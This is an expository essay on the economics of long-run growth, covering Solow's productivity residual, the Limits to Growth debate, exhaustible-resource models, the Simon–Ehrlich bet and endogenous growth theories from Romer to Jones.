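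Solow's *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957) estimated this more precisely for the American private economy outside farming from 1909 to 1949. For each year, Solow multiplied the growth in capital per hour worked by capital's share of national income, and subtracted the result from the growth in output per hour. He attributed the remainder to technical change. He used capital's share as the weight because, in competitive markets, owners of capital earn what their capital adds to output.

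Output per hour rose from 62 cents to $1.28 in constant prices. Solow chained the yearly remainders together and found that technical change had raised productivity by 81 percent. Without it, an hour's work in 1949 would have produced only about 70 cents. Technical change therefore accounted for about 57 cents of the 65-cent increase, a share Solow put at 87.5 percent, and more capital accounted for the other 8 cents.

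The share had to be so large because capital grew too little to explain the doubling of output per hour. Crawford reports that capital per worker rose by only about 30 percent over those forty years. By a rough calculation, with capital weighted at one third, that would raise output per worker by about 9 percent.

Solow's and Abramovitz's papers made the residual a central problem in economics, but others had found it earlier. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, a history of the economics of innovation, calls their finding a rediscovery and cites work by Copeland from 1937.

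### What is in the residual

Solow used "technical change" to mean anything that let the same capital and hours produce more, including better-educated workers as well as new machines. Abramovitz wrote that, because economists knew little about why productivity rises, the size of the residual was "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

Abramovitz gave reasons to think that the calculation exaggerated productivity growth. It counted all hours of work equally, though teenagers and old men had become a smaller part of the workforce. It counted buildings and equipment as capital but left out spending on education, health and research, which also raises future output. A larger economy also allows more specialisation, so some of the measured rise in productivity may have come from growth in the quantity of labour and capital. He still expected a "huge area" to remain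 unexplained after these corrections.

Later accounts have confirmed that. Jones separates out changes in the workforce, such as more schooling, which contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5 percent annual growth in output per hour from 1948 to 2013. TFP contributed 2.0 points, or 80 percent. This is not directly comparable with Solow's 87.5 percent, because Jones also credits technology with the investment it makes worthwhile. If a better engine raises incomes and people invest part of the gain in more engines, Solow's 1957 method attributes the growth from those extra engines to capital.

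Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary study of key US sectors, begin to break the residual down by dividing production into tasks. They estimate that most TFP growth came from better machines. Within tasks, the productivity of capital grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so the economy gained by moving tasks from people to machines. This supports the view that much of the residual is technology, but it does not explain why machines kept improving.

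### Exponential progress as an assumption

When Solow added technology to his 1956 model, he wrote it as A(t) = e^(gt), so it improves by a constant percentage forever. Nothing in the model produces this improvement, since no one does research and inventions cost nothing. Solow chose a simple form because arbitrary changes in technology were unlikely to lead to systematic conclusions.

The model's predictions depend heavily on this choice, even if nothing else in it changes. If TFP grew additively, by 0.013 a year from a level of 1, growth in output per worker would fall from about 2 percent a year to below 1 percent after a century. If technology instead approaches a ceiling, so does output per worker. The model therefore shows that income per person will keep growing exponentially if technology does, but it gives no reason to believe that technology will. Economists later built models in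 which people produce the new technology, and they have disputed whether even past TFP growth was exponential.

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed regularities that a growth theory should explain, including sustained growth in output per worker and a stable ratio of capital to output (Jones and Romer 2010). Solow's model with steady technical progress reproduces both. But Jones writes that economists designed all the modern growth theories with steady growth in mind, so their ability to reproduce steady growth is not independent evidence that it will last.

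Abramovitz found that American productivity had risen at a fairly constant rate since the 1880s, and called this perhaps the most significant fact in the country's economic record since the Civil War. He thought perhaps the most significant unanswered question was whether this steady rise reflected an undiminished capacity to keep raising efficiency.

### What the line implies about the next technology

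The 2 percent growth trend continued through a series of very different technologies. Edison began experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and within fifty years electricity had transformed factories and cities. Cars, antibiotics, transistors and the internet followed. In an article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones observes that none of these technologies seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

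This is a reason to doubt that any single invention will make the whole economy grow faster. Even electricity, which was about as broadly useful as an invention can be, took decades to spread. But the list contains only a handful of major technologies, and all of them left people with a large share of the work. The record therefore provides little evidence about a technology that would leave people with much less of it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

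The straight line is also consistent with two explanations that imply different risks of a slowdown. One is that a dependable process always produces another technology when the last one is exhausted. The other, which Jones (2023) suggests in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, is that growth may have stayed at 2 percent because a major new technology arrived every few decades. On that reading, growth would have slowed without electricity and slowed again without semiconductors, and it will slow in future if nothing comparable follows.

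Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested how far ahead such records can be projected. They used about 150 years of data on ten economic variables, including GDP per person in 17 countries. Starting with 48 years of data, they used six simple forecasting models to predict ranges for average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Each range was meant to contain the true figure 68 percent of the time. They then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise. For variables that behave like GDP growth, two of the models gave reasonably reliable ranges at 10 and 25 years, but none did at 50 years.

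Long-run growth is hard to predict partly because 150 years of data contain only three separate 50-year periods. Annual figures add observations but reveal little about changes that take generations. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, describe this as a shortage of information about slow movements. Using data from many countries helps somewhat, but *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, which pools more than a century of such data, still finds very wide uncertainty about growth over the next hundred years.

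Growth can also stay steady while its sources change. In his 2023 paper, Jones estimates that rising education contributed about half a percentage point of the 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s. During the twentieth century, the average American worker gained almost a year of schooling per decade, but that increase has nearly stopped, and people cannot spend ever more of their lives in school. Without further gains in education, growth would fall to about 1.5 percent even if everything else, including technology, contributed as much as before.

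## 1972 to 1992: The Limits to Growth and the economists' answer

Solow's growth model contains no land, oil or pollution. In March 1972, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth*, which presented a computer model in which any of the three could end growth. The book has sold more than three million copies, according to Pacific Standard's *The Fallacy of Endless Economic Growth*. The Club of Rome, a think tank co-founded by the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei, sponsored the work. Economists attacked the book within weeks. Their more lasting answer came two years later, when several of them worked out how an economy could keep growing while using less and less of a nonrenewable resource.

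### How World3 works

The model, World3, treats the world as a single economy and follows its population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Most of these are stocks, amounts that build up or run down over time. Flows such as births, deaths, investment and mining change the stocks, and about a hundred cause-and-effect links connect them.

Some of these links form feedback loops that drive growth. More people have more babies, and more factories produce more output, some of which becomes new factories. Other loops restrain growth. A larger population has less food per person, which raises the death rate, and machines wear out. Solow's economy settles into a steady state, but the one in World3 can collapse because it also depletes its resources. As miners exhaust the best ores, they need more capital to extract each tonne, which leaves less to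 invest elsewhere. Eventually investment is too low to replace worn-out machines. Industrial output then falls, and so does farm output, which depends on fertiliser and fuel.

Delays make this worse. In a study of the pesticide DDT, the MIT team estimated that if the world began to reduce its use in 1970 and stopped completely by 2000, the amount in fish would still rise for 11 years and would not return to its 1970 level until 1995. A society that waits for visible harm before it acts will therefore see the harm get worse before it eases. If its economy is also growing exponentially, it can grow well past what its resources and environment can support before anything slows it down. The team called this "overshoot".

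### What the runs produced

In the standard run, the relationships that held from 1900 to 1970 continue unchanged. Resources in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use, but use keeps growing. A stock that would last *s* years at today's rate lasts only ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years if use grows at rate *r*. At 4 percent growth, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a stock twice as large lasts 76. Similarly, doubling Jevons's estimate of British coal would have added only about 20 years. In the standard run, industrial growth stops well before 2100 and output collapses. Population falls later, as food and medical care run short.

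The team then added better technology, mostly from 1975 onwards:

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, with recycling that cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
| The same, with farm yields doubled | Pollution |
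| The same, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, one or two decades later |
| All of these measures together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution |

With all the measures in place, population levels off for a time and average income almost reaches the American level of the early 1970s, but growth still ends before 2100.

Each of these improvements happens only once. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter offsets two doublings of output, or 70 years of growth at 2 percent. If pollution per unit instead fell by 2 percent every year, output could grow by 2 percent a year without increasing pollution. The runs show that a limited set of one-time improvements cannot support exponential growth forever, but they do not test whether continuing improvement could. Dennis Meadows told Pacific Standard that later versions of World3 allowed for far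 greater technological advances, and in some runs even infinite resources, but that the team's conclusions stayed the same.

Four of the book's twelve scenarios did not end in collapse, by Pacific Standard's count. In those, people deliberately bring growth to an end.

### What the authors did and did not predict

The Limits to Growth included a table showing how long known reserves of each resource would last if use kept growing exponentially. Critics have often cited these figures as predictions that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. The table also shows that with five times as much of each resource, oil would last 50 years instead of 20, and copper 48 instead of 21. The book added that actual supplies would depend on prices, mining technology and substitutes.

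The table's calculations were a poor guide to supply because they relied on reserves, which include only what companies have already found and can extract at a profit. Reserves grow as companies explore and technology improves. The world has since used more than twice the 455 billion barrels of oil listed in the table, yet its reserves are still larger than they were in 1970.

*The Limits to Growth* said that none of its computer outputs was a prediction, and it omitted the vertical scales from its graphs. It claimed to show only the general pattern, just as one can know that a thrown ball will come down without knowing exactly where. But it also set two deadlines, neither of which has passed. It said that the growth of population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest" unless the system changed substantially, and that most important non-renewable resources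 would be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially.

### The economists' criticism

On the day *The Limits to Growth* was launched, Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker of the research institute Resources for the Future objected in the *Washington Post* that its results were very sensitive to assumptions about uncertain matters, according to the institute's *Limits to the Growth Debate*. Nordhaus's more detailed 1973 attack, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, criticized a book by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester, who had designed the prototype of World3. Bardi, a defender of the MIT study, writes that the criticism clearly extended to *The Limits to Growth*.

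Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not taken a single relationship in the model from real data. In one of Forrester's curves, a higher standard of living raised the birth rate, but actual birth rates fall as countries grow richer. Forrester replied that the curve held everything else constant, while in the data other factors change too. Nordhaus also found that the model's collapse could disappear once he allowed for technological progress or substitutes for scarce resources.

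The point about births has little force against World3, in which people want fewer children as industrial output per person rises. The complaint about data is stronger, because the MIT team admitted that it had very little evidence on how global pollution affects life expectancy. It assumed that ten times as much pollution would have almost no effect and that a hundred times as much would have a large one. It reported that other plausible curves for this effect led to the same general pattern. In an interview that appears in Spanish in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus did credit the team with making explicit and quantitative what people had previously grasped only as an impression.

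Nordhaus (1992) returned to the subject in *Lethal Model 2* when the team published an update, *Beyond the Limits*. He found the model almost unchanged. It still did not allow producers to replace scarce inputs such as land with abundant ones, and it still had no ongoing technological change. He also doubted that the general pattern was as robust as the team believed. In a much simpler model of population and output, he produced steady growth, regular oscillations or chaotic fluctuations by changing only two numbers.

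Simons, in *Technology Benchmarks for Sustained Economic Growth*, treats this disagreement as a question of how fast technology improves. In the model, growth damages the environment and the damage reduces output. If environmental technology improves too slowly, output can rise and then collapse, but some rate of improvement is always fast enough to prevent this. However, cleaner technology also lets the economy grow faster, so the economy may reach a dangerous threshold sooner. It can therefore collapse even if its technology is better at every date than that of an economy that survives. This supports the MIT team's observation that removing one limit can speed an economy towards the next. It also means that settling the disagreement requires knowing how fast particular technologies improve.

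### Comparing World3 with what happened

By 2014 there were more than forty years of data to compare with the standard run. The Australian researcher Graham Turner concluded that the world was following that scenario closely and that a collapse might begin within ten years or have already begun, Pacific Standard reports.

Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2020) compared newer data with four scenarios from the 2004 edition of the book. In a later account, *The Limits to Growth model* (2022), Herrington names them as "business as usual", "business as usual 2" (which has more resources), "comprehensive technology" and "stabilised world". The best fits were "business as usual 2" and "comprehensive technology", rather than the original "business as usual" scenario that Turner had found closest. Growth stops within a decade or two in both, but pollution then causes a collapse in "business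 as usual 2", while output declines without collapsing in "comprehensive technology".

The data therefore could not show whether a collapse was coming. All the scenarios begin with the same history, and most stay close together until growth stops. A good match during the rise shows that the MIT team projected population and output reasonably well, but a simple exponential curve might have too. The mechanism that causes the collapse hardly affects the figures until the turning point.

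Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted World3's parameters to fit the data better. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. This is weak evidence for a collapse because they kept the model structure that produces it. Fitting that structure to data from a period of growth can change the date of a peak much more easily than it can rule one out.

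Some of World3's dates have already proved wrong. In the 1992 base run, as Nordhaus describes it, food per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40 percent in three decades, while industrial output per person peaks around 2010. Both were actually higher in the early 2020s than in the years when the model had them peaking. A summary at Resilience says industrial output starts to decline in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. The decade to 2035 should therefore test the model better than the previous fifty years did.

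### How output can grow while resource use shrinks

In 1974, Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal published models of an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource. A simple version adds the resource to the earlier production function:

Y = A × K^α × R^γ × L^(1−α−γ)

R is the amount of the resource used each year and γ is its weight, or share of national income.

A finite stock can last forever if people use a little less of it each year. If use falls by 2 percent a year, total use from now on adds up to 50 times this year's. A stock that would last 50 years at the current rate therefore never runs out, although after a century annual use is only 13 percent of today's.

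Suppose resource use falls at a rate *b*, population and the workforce grow at a rate *n*, and TFP grows at a rate *g*. Output then grows at

*g* + α × (growth of capital) − γ*b* + (1 − α − γ)*n*

With a constant saving rate, capital eventually grows as fast as output. Putting that into the formula and subtracting population growth gives

growth of output per person = [*g* − γ(*b* + *n*)] / (1 − α)

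Output per person therefore keeps growing as long as TFP growth exceeds γ(*b* + *n*). Here γ*b* is the loss from using less of the resource, and γ*n* is the loss from sharing it among more people. If γ is 0.05, *b* is 2 percent and *n* is 1 percent, TFP has to grow by more than 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 percent a year. Nordhaus puts past TFP growth in developed countries at about 1 to 2 percent. With TFP growth of 1.3 percent and a weight on capital of one third, output per person would grow by about 1.7 percent a year, compared with just under 2 percent if the resource were not becoming scarcer.

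Nordhaus makes a similar calculation but adds a fixed supply of land and uses larger weights, which gives a threshold of 0.25 percent a year. He points out that living standards eventually shrink towards nothing just below this threshold and grow forever just above it. The World3 economy has no ongoing technological change by assumption, so it is below the threshold.

The rate *b* is partly a choice, because people who use less of the resource today can let its use decline more slowly afterwards. As *b* approaches zero, the condition becomes *g* > γ*n*, and γ*n* is only 0.05 percent a year in the example. Stiglitz derived a condition of this kind.

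Solow asked what would be possible without technological progress. If the population is constant and capital has a larger weight than the resource, people can consume the same amount forever by steadily building more capital. For example, if the weights are 0.3 and 0.05, doubling capital lets the economy produce the same output with one sixty-fourth of the resource. This can keep consumption constant, but growth still requires better technology.

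### When the resource is essential

The claim that doubling the amount of machinery can replace 98 percent of a fuel or metal sounds implausible, and it comes from the formula rather than from evidence. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, so more capital can always make up for less of the resource, however little is left. Dasgupta and Heal also examined other elasticities. When the elasticity is below one, every unit of output needs some minimum amount of the resource.

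The table shows the difference this makes. The resource starts with a 5 percent share of income, and its use falls by 2 percent a year. The other inputs together grow by 2 percent a year. Output starts at 1.

| Year | Resource use | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.5, each unit of the resource going 4 percent further every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
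| 50 | 0.36 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.9 | 19 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 35 | 0.3 | 52 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times resource use on this scale, no matter how much capital people build. This ceiling starts far above output and falls by 2 percent a year. Output more than doubles in 73 years and then declines, and after about 150 years even unlimited capital couldn't keep it at its starting level. This economy rises and collapses much as World3 does, although it has no delays or pollution.

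General technological progress raises the ceiling, because higher TFP means more output from all inputs, including the resource. But to keep output per person growing, TFP would now have to rise faster than *b* + *n*, which is 3 percent a year instead of 0.15 percent. That is well above the historical rate. Progress that makes only the resource go further would also work, as in the last column, if it is faster than 3 percent a year. Progress anywhere in the economy can compensate for the shrinking resource when the elasticity is one, but when it is below one, better machines or better-educated workers don't help unless they also reduce the amount of the resource needed per unit of output.

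A substitute could remove the problem entirely, as oil did for British coal. Dasgupta and Heal also modelled an economy in which people expect to find a substitute but do not know when. Without one, a rise in the resource's share of income would probably give warning of the decline. In the fourth column of the table, that share rises from 5 percent to 28 percent after 50 years and 74 percent after a century. Nordhaus wrote that a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". High prices would encourage people to look for substitutes, but they cannot guarantee that any exist.

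Pollution can limit output in the same way if every unit of output emits a fixed amount. Nordhaus supposed that a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would be catastrophic. Natural processes would then remove enough carbon to allow emissions of about 7.5 billion tonnes a year, compared with 6 billion when he wrote. If emissions per unit of output could not fall, world output could never rise more than about a quarter above its 1992 level. He did not think any of these assumptions had proved realistic, but the example shows that general technological progress would not raise the limit unless it cut emissions per unit of output.

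### The thermodynamic objection

Some economists rejected the whole approach. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), argued that, in physical terms, an economy only turns concentrated energy and ordered materials into waste heat and scattered rubbish. Physicists measure this loss of usable energy as a rise in entropy, which cannot be undone in a closed system. Georgescu-Roegen concluded that even a constant population using mined resources at a constant rate would eventually exhaust them. He thought people should use their iron to make the ploughs they needed, not luxury cars or even tractors.

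His student Herman Daly developed this into a case for a steady-state economy, in which the population and the stock of goods stay roughly constant and people use as little energy and material as possible to maintain both. Daly argued that capital and resources are mostly complements. More fishing boats are useless without fish, and a cook can't bake a bigger cake from less flour by buying a larger oven. On this view, Solow's formula describes something physically impossible, because it lets resource use fall almost to zero while output stays the same or grows.

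Economists gave two main replies. Nordhaus argued that the second law of thermodynamics adds no separate cost. Almost all the usable energy that people draw down is in fuels, which already have a price, so a further deduction for entropy would count the same scarcity twice. The Earth also receives energy from the sun, and Georgescu-Roegen himself had written that the whole stock of natural resources was worth no more than a few days of sunlight. Nordhaus therefore put the drag on growth from entropy at zero for as long as the sun shines. Stiglitz later defended the 1974 models by writing that nobody took their infinite horizon literally and that they were meant to help answer questions about the next 50 or 60 years.

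These are good answers about the coming decades, but economists who give them concede much of the longer-run argument. Sunlight is plentiful but arrives at a fixed rate, and every physical process needs energy. Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, models this by splitting the energy needed to make a product into a fixed minimum and a remainder that shrinks as producers learn. Once they have removed most of the remainder, energy use grows as fast as production. Pueyo also criticizes Solow for asserting, without evidence, that technology would offset scarcity.

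Daly's cake and Pueyo's minimum both concern making a single product, but people could spend their money on better recipes instead of larger cakes. Whether the elasticity for the whole economy is below one depends on how much people will value things that need little energy or material.

### The Simon and Ehrlich wager

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would make resources more plentiful, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had forecast mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), accepted with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren. They chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of this $1,000 basket was higher in September 1990, and they would pay him the difference if it was lower.

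World population grew by about 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper after adjusting for inflation. The basket lost more than half its value, so Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was lucky with his dates. Metals were expensive in 1980 after a decade of commodity booms, and the price of tin fell especially far after an international agreement supporting it collapsed in 1985. Economists who re-ran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich's side would have won roughly three-fifths of the time. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the original bet had run until 2011, after a boom in Chinese demand. A single decade is very weak evidence about long-run scarcity, because Ehrlich could win most decades even if metals became cheaper over the whole century, since a few steep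 falls can outweigh many smaller rises.

In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare. Unlike the metals in the first bet, most of the items on the new list had no market price that rewarded people for finding more or using less.

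### What commodity prices show

Longer price records are more reliable, but the trend they show depends on what commodity prices are compared with. Nordhaus divided American resource prices by wages. On that measure, oil and coal prices fell by a factor of five to six and a half between 1880 and 1970, and copper, iron ore, lead and zinc prices fell by 1.6 to 2.4 percent a year over about a century. Even farmland prices fell by 0.8 percent a year after 1890. The main exception was standing timber, whose price rose by 1.5 percent a year from 1910 to 1986. The general decline stopped around 1970, and most of the prices were stable or rising relative to wages over the next two decades.

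Simon's case looks weaker when commodity prices are compared with other consumer prices. The economist David Jacks, who studied 40 commodities from 1850 to 2015, found that their inflation-adjusted prices had risen modestly since 1950, with booms and slumps lasting decades. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who share Simon's outlook, calculated that 50 commodities became 36 percent cheaper after inflation between 1980 and 2017, but 65 percent cheaper relative to hourly incomes. Their series, like the wager, begins in a year of high prices.

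The wage comparison shows whether resources have become a heavier burden on living standards, and over the long run they have not. But wages rise with productivity throughout the economy, so a metal can become harder to extract and still cost fewer hours of work. Nordhaus's analysis suggests that resource-saving technology also contributed to the long decline. Labour and capital grew faster than the supply of land and many resources, so if inputs are hard to substitute for one another, resource prices should have risen relative to wages unless technology was saving resources particularly fast. The fall in prices is therefore compatible with an elasticity of substitution below one, as long as this kind of technological progress continues.

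### How much scarcity slows growth

Nordhaus also tried to estimate how much scarcity would slow growth in the future. He compared two versions of the world economy from 1980 to 2050. In one, resources become scarcer and more expensive. In the other, unlimited amounts are available at today's prices. The difference is the drag on growth:

| Source of the drag | Reduction in growth (percentage points a year) |
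|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 0.029 |
| Entropy | 0 |
| Land | 0.052 |
| Greenhouse warming | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 0.044 |
| Total | 0.31 |

On these figures, output in 2050 would be about 19 percent lower than with unlimited resources, and growth in output per person would fall from 1.6 to about 1.3 percent a year. This drag would have to be about five times as large to stop growth in output per person.

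Nordhaus called the figures extremely tentative, and some are much weaker than others. Energy accounts for half of the total, and that estimate comes from a model he had built in the 1970s. The cost of solar electricity fell by roughly 90 percent during the 2010s, which suggests that this part of the drag may be too high. For minerals, he and his colleagues studied copper in detail and extended the result to other metals. The figure for warming has much less support. It assumes a loss of 2 percent of income in 2050, a compromise between early estimates of the damage and of the cost of preventing it. The total leaves out tropical deforestation, plagues and the loss of genetic diversity, which have no market prices from which to estimate their cost.

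## 1986 to 1999: theories of where innovation comes from

In Solow's growth model and the resource models of 1974, technology improves without anyone doing research. From 1986, economists built models in which people invent things for profit. They soon disagreed about whether such an economy could keep growing at a constant rate, and much of the disagreement was about the value of one exponent.

### Ideas as shareable goods

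In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the American economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on the difference between rival and nonrival goods. Coal is a rival good because two power stations cannot burn the same tonne, whereas a turbine design is nonrival because any number of stations can use it.

Skills are rival too. A person who can add cannot use that skill in two places at once, teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die. A design, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy and can still be used after its inventor dies. A person can learn only so much in a lifetime, but the stock of designs available to them has no such limit.

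A company needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that someone wrote once. Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that output per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, rather than ideas per person. In Malthus's economy, an extra person left everyone else with less land, but when output depends on ideas, an extra person may invent something that everyone can use.

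Romer illustrates the effect on production with a maker of disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles that to 4 million without more engineering. If the company had also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce 6 million megabytes. Doubling every input would have tripled output, an example of what economists call increasing returns to scale.

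Increasing returns make it hard for firms to pay their engineers. If competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, sales would cover the workers' wages and the interest on the factory, but not the design. Earlier theories avoided this problem. Solow treated technology as free to everyone, and in 1962 Kenneth Arrow treated knowledge as a by-product of building machines. Romer's 1986 model behaved in much the same way as Arrow's, because it tied knowledge to capital in a fixed proportion. In the 1990 model, firms deliberately pay for research because patents let them charge more than their production costs.

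### Romer's model

Skilled people in this model either make goods or do research. Researchers design new types of machine. A firm that buys a design gets a permanent patent, builds the machine and rents it out at a monopoly price. Competing firms bid up the price of each design until it equals the present value of the profits. A design that will earn $1 million a year forever sells for $20 million if the interest rate is 5 percent. That money pays the researchers, and people move between research and making goods until both pay the same.

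New types of machine matter because each additional machine of the same type adds less than the one before. Suppose each type contributes the square root of the number of machines of that type in use. A hundred machines then contribute 10 if they are all of one type, 20 if they are split evenly among four types, and almost 32 if they are split evenly among ten. Investment in a fixed set of machine types runs into diminishing returns, as it does in Solow's model, but new designs keep investment worthwhile.

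A patent stops other firms from making the machine but not from studying it. Every design therefore adds to a stock of knowledge that all researchers use free of charge:

new designs per year = δ × skilled people in research × existing designs

The constant δ measures how productive researchers are. An engineer today has no more ability than an equally educated engineer of a century ago, but can draw on another hundred years of solved problems. Dividing both sides of the equation by the number of existing designs shows that technology grows at a rate of δ times the number of skilled people in research, so a constant number of researchers can keep it growing at a constant rate forever.

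The interest rate governs how many people do research, because the costs come first and the profits later. Romer derives

*g* = δH − Λ*r*

where *g* is the growth rate, H is the total stock of skills, *r* is the interest rate and Λ depends on the weights of the inputs in production. With equal weights on skills, ordinary labour and machines, Λ is 1.5. Suppose technology would grow by 8 percent a year if every skilled person did research, and the interest rate is 2 percent plus the growth rate. The economy then grows by 2 percent a year, with a quarter of its skills in research. If it had twice as many skilled people, it would grow by 5.2 percent. If it had fewer than three-eighths as many, nobody would do research and it would not grow at all.

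Growth never ends in the model because the last term in the equation for new designs makes researchers' output proportional to existing knowledge. Romer wrote that unbounded growth was therefore "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If each new design helped later researchers less than the one before, skilled people would gradually leave research and growth would slow. Romer chose strict proportionality partly because it made the mathematics easier, and partly because there was no recent evidence that research opportunities were shrinking. This kind of theory could not settle whether they eventually would, which was a question for data.

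### Creative destruction

Nothing in Romer's model becomes obsolete. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt added obsolescence in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992). The economist Joseph Schumpeter had used the term "creative destruction" in 1942 for the way new products ruin the firms that make the old ones.

In their model, better versions of a product form a ladder. A firm that reaches the next rung patents a version that is, say, 10 percent more productive, takes the whole market and earns monopoly profits until another firm climbs one rung higher. Research raises a firm's chance of reaching the next rung, but nobody knows when that will happen. The current leader has less reason to do research than an outsider, because a new version would partly replace profits the leader already earns.

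The threat of being replaced by a rival greatly reduces the value of an innovation to the firm that makes it. A profit of $10 million a year is worth $200 million at 5 percent interest if it lasts forever. If there is also a 20 percent chance each year that a rival takes the market, it is worth 10/(0.05 + 0.20) = $40 million. Firms hire researchers until the expected value of one more researcher's work no longer exceeds the wage. If they expect a lot of research in the future, they do less now, because the profits from success will not last as long.

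Average growth is the number of innovations per year times the logarithm of the step between rungs. A 10 percent step every five years gives 0.2 × ln 1.1, or about 1.9 percent a year.

The two models differ on whether markets produce enough research. In Romer's model they produce too little, because inventors earn nothing from what later researchers learn from them and receive only part of the value their designs add to output. In Aghion and Howitt's model, an innovator also takes profits from the previous leader. Because this transfer rewards the innovator without benefiting society, markets can produce too much research as well as too little.

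In all of these models, growth can continue indefinitely because each innovation raises productivity by the same percentage and later innovations are no harder to achieve than earlier ones.

### The equation for new ideas

A more general equation makes this assumption visible:

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^φ

Ȧ is the yearly increase in technology, A is its present level, and L is now the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their discoveries. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if past discoveries help, as computers and calculus do, and negative if people make the easy discoveries first and leave the hard ones.

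Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

*g* = δ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

With a constant number of researchers, the top of this fraction is constant. The growth rate is then constant only if the bottom is too, which requires φ to be exactly 1. The table shows what happens at other values of φ if growth starts at 2 percent a year and the level of technology starts at 1.

| φ | Technology after 100 years | Growth rate after 100 years | Technology after 1,000 years | Growth rate after 1,000 years |
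|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.3 | 2.5% | infinite by year 500 | – |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2% | 490 million | 2% |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 1.7% | 59,000 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.7% | 21 | 0.1% |
| −2 | 1.9 | 0.3% | 3.9 | 0.03% |

The fact that everyone can use the same idea does not imply that φ equals one, because a shared design can make the next one either easier or harder to find. However, values of 0.9 and 1 lead to similar results for a century, so a theory that assumes φ equals one may still be a good guide to the next fifty years even if it is wrong about the next thousand.

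Technology also keeps improving in every row of the table. When φ is zero, it grows by the same amount each year, and when φ is −2, it still almost quadruples in a thousand years. When φ is below one, a constant number of researchers can't sustain constant percentage growth, but technology can still grow without end.

### Jones's test

If φ is one, the growth rate is δ · L^λ, so more researchers must mean faster growth. Jones (1995) pointed out that growth rates had shown no upward trend, even though the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially, rising more than fivefold in the United States since the early 1950s. If λ is one, a fivefold increase in researchers should have raised growth from 2 percent to 10 percent. Even if λ is only a half, growth should have risen to about 4.5 percent.

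In *Growth*, Jones (1998) describes another awkward consequence of the equation. If a fixed share of a growing population does research, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. With population growth of 1 percent a year and λ equal to one, the growth rate of output per person would double every 70 years, which did not happen in the twentieth century.

Official counts of researchers leave out most people who start new firms, and they overstate the increase in research if companies moved informal tinkering into research departments. Some other change might also have slowed growth just enough to hide the effect of more research, but it would have had to keep pace with the number of researchers for decades. The test is therefore strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which total research determines the growth rate.

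### Semi-endogenous growth

Jones's solution was to let φ be less than one. The growth rate δ · L^λ / A^(1−φ) then stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, the top grows at λ*n*. If technology grows at a rate *g*, the bottom grows at (1 − φ)*g*. Setting these equal gives

*g* = λ*n* / (1 − φ)

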